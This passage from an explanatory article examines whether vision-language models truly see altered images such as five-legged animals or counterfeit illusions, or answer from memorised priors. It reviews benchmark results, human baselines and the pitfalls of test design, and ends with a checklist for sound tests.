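The results are still a reason for caution in interpreting tests with counterfeits, because an added part is often close to the existing ones. An Audi badge with a fifth ring is a row of overlapping circles, and the four models counted overlapping circles correctly only 39% of the time. If one of them said such a badge had four rings, poor vision would explain the error about as well as memory of the brand.

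Later models do much better on BlindTest. Alibaba's Qwen team lists scores of 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.9% for its own Qwen3.5-27B. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so some of this improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

A model can also see shapes clearly and still compare them badly. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) showed models an object made of two to six shapes, then a second picture in which the whole object had moved or turned. The models had to say whether one piece had also shifted. None did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Three gained 12 to 17 points when the object stayed in place or when its pieces weren't connected. The paper's conference abstract lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that fail the team's tests. A counterfeit Müller-Lyer figure also requires a comparison,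 so a model might locate the ends of both shafts and still judge their lengths badly.

A model can be much better at some visual tasks than at others. BabyVision is a set of 388 basic visual tasks, such as following a line through a tangle. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% overall, the highest of the models tested. It scored 83.3% on tracing lines, but neither it nor any other model tested scored above 20.5% on counting blocks in three-dimensional stacks. Alibaba Cloud lists two overall scores for the later Qwen3.5-397B, 52.3% and 43.3%.

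A general vision score can't show that a model could have seen a particular change. Matched controls give better evidence. For example, GPT-5 often made errors on the plain images made by Sun and colleagues, which suggests that poor vision explains some of its errors on the altered illusions.

Whether a model "could see" something also depends on whether the claim is about its vision encoder or the whole model. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the vision encoders of two small models and read the answers to two BlindTest tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had the information, but the complete models couldn't reliably give the right answers.

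### Was the question clear?

For the textbook Müller-Lyer figure, "Which line looks longer?" and "Which line is longer?" have different answers, and Watanabe's models changed their answers when the wording changed. In a counterfeit with clearly unequal shafts, the longer line also looks longer, so a model that replies "equal" is wrong under either wording.

The model may also treat the question as a request for the standard answer. A teacher who shows a class two lines with arrowheads usually expects to hear that they are equal. Similarly, "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species.

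Vo and colleagues also used the wording "Count the legs of this animal", which is much harder to interpret that way. Across all seven subjects, the five models averaged 16.45% on the "how many" version and 17.65% on the "count" version, so such a misunderstanding can explain very few of the errors.

Models do take cues from the questioner. In one condition, Watanabe falsely told the models that one of two items was slightly larger, then asked which looked larger. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 named a side on the plain controls, it chose the one it had been told was larger 84% of the time. On the working illusions, the models' choices mostly followed the illusion rather than the false statement. The questioner's suggestion seems to have mattered most when the picture gave no reason to choose either side.

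A tester could make the question clearer by adding "even if the number is unusual", but this also signals that something may be wrong with the picture. The hint that helped GPT-4.1 count the legs of altered animals may have worked partly by making it more likely to guess an unusual number. Adding the same words to questions about normal animals would help detect such guessing.

### How well do people do?

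Some of the human scores in these comparisons are assumptions or come from very few people. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100% on BlindTest. Berman and Deng's human scores of 99.5 to 100% come from an evaluator on their own team. BabyVision has a measured adult score of 94.1%, and 80 children also took a smaller set of its tests. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old.

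The timed leg-counting test by Vo and colleagues is more useful for counterfeits. Each person saw five normal and five altered animals and had unlimited time to answer. The table gives the full results.

| Viewing time | Normal animals, correct | Altered animals, correct | Altered animals, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 93.33% | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 98.75% | 70.00% | 17.50% |
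| 1 second | 97.86% | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 100.00% | 93.75% | 5.00% |

The paper's discussion puts human accuracy on the benchmark at about 45% to 96%, which doesn't match these results. The study also covered only animal legs, so it provides no human baseline for the flags, logos or game boards.

The test differed slightly for people and models. People chose from a list of numbers, and after a few pictures they could learn that some animals had extra legs. The models' prompts didn't mention this possibility. Even so, people who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second were right half the time, compared with 2.12% for the models. People scored high when they had two seconds to look, which also confirms that the extra legs were visible.

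People can miss large changes when nobody tells them to look. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked each pedestrian for directions. While two people carried a door between them, a different person took the stranger's place. About half of the pedestrians didn't notice. They are a poor comparison for a model asked to count a dog's legs, but a better one for a model that describes the dog without mentioning its fifth leg.

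People also remember logos badly. In 2015, Adam Blake, Meenely Nazarian and Alan Castel asked 85 students to draw Apple's logo from memory, and only one drew it without error. Fewer than half picked the correct logo from a set of similar ones. This weakness might help people with counterfeit logos, because someone who doesn't remember how many stripes a shoe should have can't answer from memory. Better human results on logos could therefore come partly from weaker priors.

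### Was the wrong answer the well-known one?

Accuracy alone often doesn't show whether a model is recalling a familiar image or guessing. In the BlindTest task with overlapping circles, each picture had five to nine circles arranged like the Olympic rings. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 20.25% of the time. A model that always answered "five", the number of Olympic rings, would score 20%, but so would one that picked at random from five to nine, so telling them apart would require looking at their wrong answers.

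Even a wrong answer that gives the usual number doesn't show why the prior decided the answer. When people in the leg-counting study miscounted an altered animal's legs, they gave the usual number 58 to 83% of the time, depending on how long they had seen the animal. They presumably relied on the usual number because they hadn't seen enough. The models gave the usual number in 96% of their errors on animals. This is strong evidence that priors influenced the models' answers, but it doesn't show whether the models could have seen the extra leg.

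### Is it rational to trust the prior?

A defender of the models could accept that they relied on priors and deny that this was a mistake. Suppose that one dog photo in 10,000 shows a dog with five legs. A model reads the number as five in 95% of those photos, and also, by mistake, in 5% of all other dog photos. In a million photos:

- 100 dogs have five legs, and the model reads 95 of them as five.
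- 999,900 dogs don't, and the model reads 49,995 of them as five.

After a reading of five, the probability that the dog really has five legs is

95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2%.

To be right as often as possible, the model should answer "four".

The calculation is correct, but the model has to answer a question about this particular dog. A prior based on all dog photos may be unsuitable, since people seldom ask how many legs a dog has unless something looks odd. If one in ten of the dogs that people asked about had five legs, the same reading would be right 68% of the time. Some mistakes may also be more serious than others. Someone who checks photographs for injuries or manufacturing defects needs the rare cases reported, even if this causes some false alarms.

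Repeated readings can also make the result more reliable. The model is 19 times as likely to report five legs for a five-legged dog as for any other dog (0.95 / 0.05), so each report of five legs multiplies the odds that the dog has five by 19, provided the errors are independent. The probability rises from 0.2% after one such report to 3.5% after two, 41% after three and 93% after four. Running the same model on the same image again may repeat the same mistake, while a closer crop is more likely to provide new evidence.

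One way to test the defence is to improve the visual evidence, because a model that weighs its prior against the image should then change its answer. People gave the usual number less often when they could look for longer. When Vo and colleagues enlarged the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side, the models' average accuracy rose only from 15.43% to 18.28%. The defence works only if the larger images gave the models little more usable evidence. Otherwise, the models gave the added evidence too little weight.

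### Have models seen the counterfeits before?

A model may give the right answer about a counterfeit because it has memorised that answer too. Once a picture of a five-legged dog is online with the answer "five", a model can memorise the picture and its answer, just as it can memorise the textbook Müller-Lyer figure. The picture then works like a genuine stimulus for that model, because the well-known answer is correct. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues avoided published eye tests for this reason.

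The obvious remedy is to use new pictures, and *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automatic way to make them. A language model writes a description and a question, and image generators draw or edit the picture. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then tries to answer the question, and the program discards the items Gemini gets right. People check the rest and fix the images and questions where necessary.

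Their benchmark, SABRE-Prior, has 100 cases in each of four categories. One category has an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. Another has objects made of an unusual material, such as a furry mug, and a third has objects with an unusual number of parts. The last has questions that the picture can't answer, such as what is inside a closed box, so the correct answer is "unknown". The table gives percent accuracy.

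| Model | Unexpected object | Unusual material | Number of parts | Unanswerable question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

The low scores for unexpected objects come partly from strict scoring. Each case has an original and an edited picture, with two yes-or-no questions about each picture, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. A model that answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 41% of cases. Claude's lead comes from the unanswerable questions, which test whether a model responds that it can't tell. On the other three kinds alone, Gemini has the highest average.

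Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on the older VLMBias and 22.3% on SABRE-Prior. If the two sets were equally hard and the difference came entirely from memorised answers, we could estimate the memorised share m of VLMBias from

0.603 = m + (1 − m) × 0.223,

which gives m ≈ 0.49. But the sets aren't equally hard. Lan and colleagues chose the SABRE-Prior items because Gemini had failed them, a selection effect like the one in B-Clean. The two benchmarks also use different types of question. The other five models took no part in the filtering and also did badly, but items that are hard for one model are often hard for others. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Gemini had memorised VLMBias.

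A better test would be to make two sets of pictures by the same method, filter neither, and publish only one. If later models improved much more on the published set, memorisation would be the likely cause.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether flaws in the generated images caused the failures. They edited 20 real photographs to change the number of parts, and Gemini got 6 right (30%), compared with 26 of 100 for the generated images. With only 20 photographs, Gemini's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. The real photographs went through the same kind of editing, so the comparison can't rule out problems caused by the edits.

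### Learning to expect a trick

If a model's training includes many five-legged dogs, it may learn to answer "five" whenever someone asks it to count a dog's legs, and it could then pass on counterfeits it has never seen. In VLMBias, all the altered mammals have one extra leg, so this habit would succeed on all of them. It would fail on ordinary dogs and on dogs with three legs.

Training on counterfeits can also improve a model's vision, for example by teaching it to count legs carefully whatever the animal. To distinguish this improvement from a habit learned in training, a test should include normal pictures and kinds of change that were uncommon in earlier benchmarks. SABRE-Prior includes normal pictures in its questions about objects and materials, but its counting questions all use altered ones.

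### When a model uses tools

Many current models can crop an image or run code on it. Cropping enlarges a detail, but the model still has to count the legs or compare the lines. A program that measures the two shafts of a Müller-Lyer figure does the comparison for the model. In both cases the complete system may meet the behavioural definition of perception, but a correct answer from the program is little evidence that the model could compare the lines without it.

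Choosing to use a tool is a separate ability. In tests by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini used its image tools on only 10.87% of the logo questions, so it could have scored low on them partly because it rarely looked closer.

Lan and colleagues tried two aids on Qwen3.5 27B, and both lowered its average score. Adding markers to regions of the image lowered the score from 23.0% to 16.8%, and comparing the model's predictions for the original image and a distorted version lowered it to 19.5%. The markers slightly improved the results for unexpected objects but lowered those for unusual materials from 46% to 24%. A failure with a particular aid therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability the aid was meant to support.

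### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied a distinction from linguistics and cognitive science to results like these. Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does under particular conditions. A tired speaker may make grammatical mistakes but still know the grammar. A difference in performance is therefore good evidence of a difference in competence only if the conditions were fair to both the human and the machine.

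Firestone recommends that researchers place human-like limits on machines and machine-like limits on people, and adapt the task to test the same ability in both. For example, people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so a network that receives the whole image in full detail has an advantage. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can normally describe what they see in their own words. Zhou and Firestone placed a similar limit on people by asking them to choose among a network's labels for fooling images.

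Response limits can also hide a model's abilities. Lan and colleagues allowed most models only 8 to 16 tokens per answer and asked them not to explain, so the scores may underestimate what these models can do with time to reason. In one version of Berman and Deng's object test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in all 11 cases in which it wrote more than 10 tokens. Eleven cases are few, and the model determined when to write more, but whether longer answers cause the improvement is worth testing.

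Berman and Deng's second task is a clearer example. The picture is a grid of coloured shapes, each labelled with the name of another, and the model has to follow the labels from shape to shape. OpenAI's o4-mini often replied that it couldn't read the text. When Berman and Deng showed it single tiles, it read all 20 correctly. Its refusals were therefore poor evidence that it couldn't read the labels, though it may not have been able to read them reliably in the crowded grid.

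The distinction could become an excuse for any failure, since there is always some condition to blame. To avoid this, researchers need to name the limit they suspect, remove it and test again. One way is to put solved examples in the prompt. These helped Gemma-4 31B so much on images of altered animals that it must already have had much of the ability it needed. Given examples and a hint, o4-mini nearly stopped answering with the usual number of legs, but it still couldn't count the legs in the image.

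### Checks for a sound test

A single test can't rule out every alternative explanation, but each of these checks prevents a specific error.

| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Mix genuine images with the counterfeits and report both scores | Giving credit to a model that has learned to expect a trick |
| Show the same change without the familiar subject | Mistaking poor vision for recall |
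| Report how often wrong answers match the well-known one, and change some counts by more than one | Treating an ordinary miscount as recall |
| Ask a question and its opposite | Mistaking a habit of saying "yes" for a judgement about the picture |
| Specify whether the question is about appearance or physical fact | Marking an answer wrong because the model understood the question differently |
| Vary the size of the change | Treating a model that misses subtle differences as one that ignores the image |
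| Give people the same pictures, warnings and answer options | Blaming models for errors that people also make, or giving people an unfair advantage |
| Make new pictures and keep some private | Mistaking a memorised counterfeit for perception |
| Don't filter the pictures with the models being compared | Lowering a model's score by selecting the items it fails |
| Test with and without tools, and with room to reason | Mistaking a limit on the response for a lack of ability, or a tool's measurement for the model's own |
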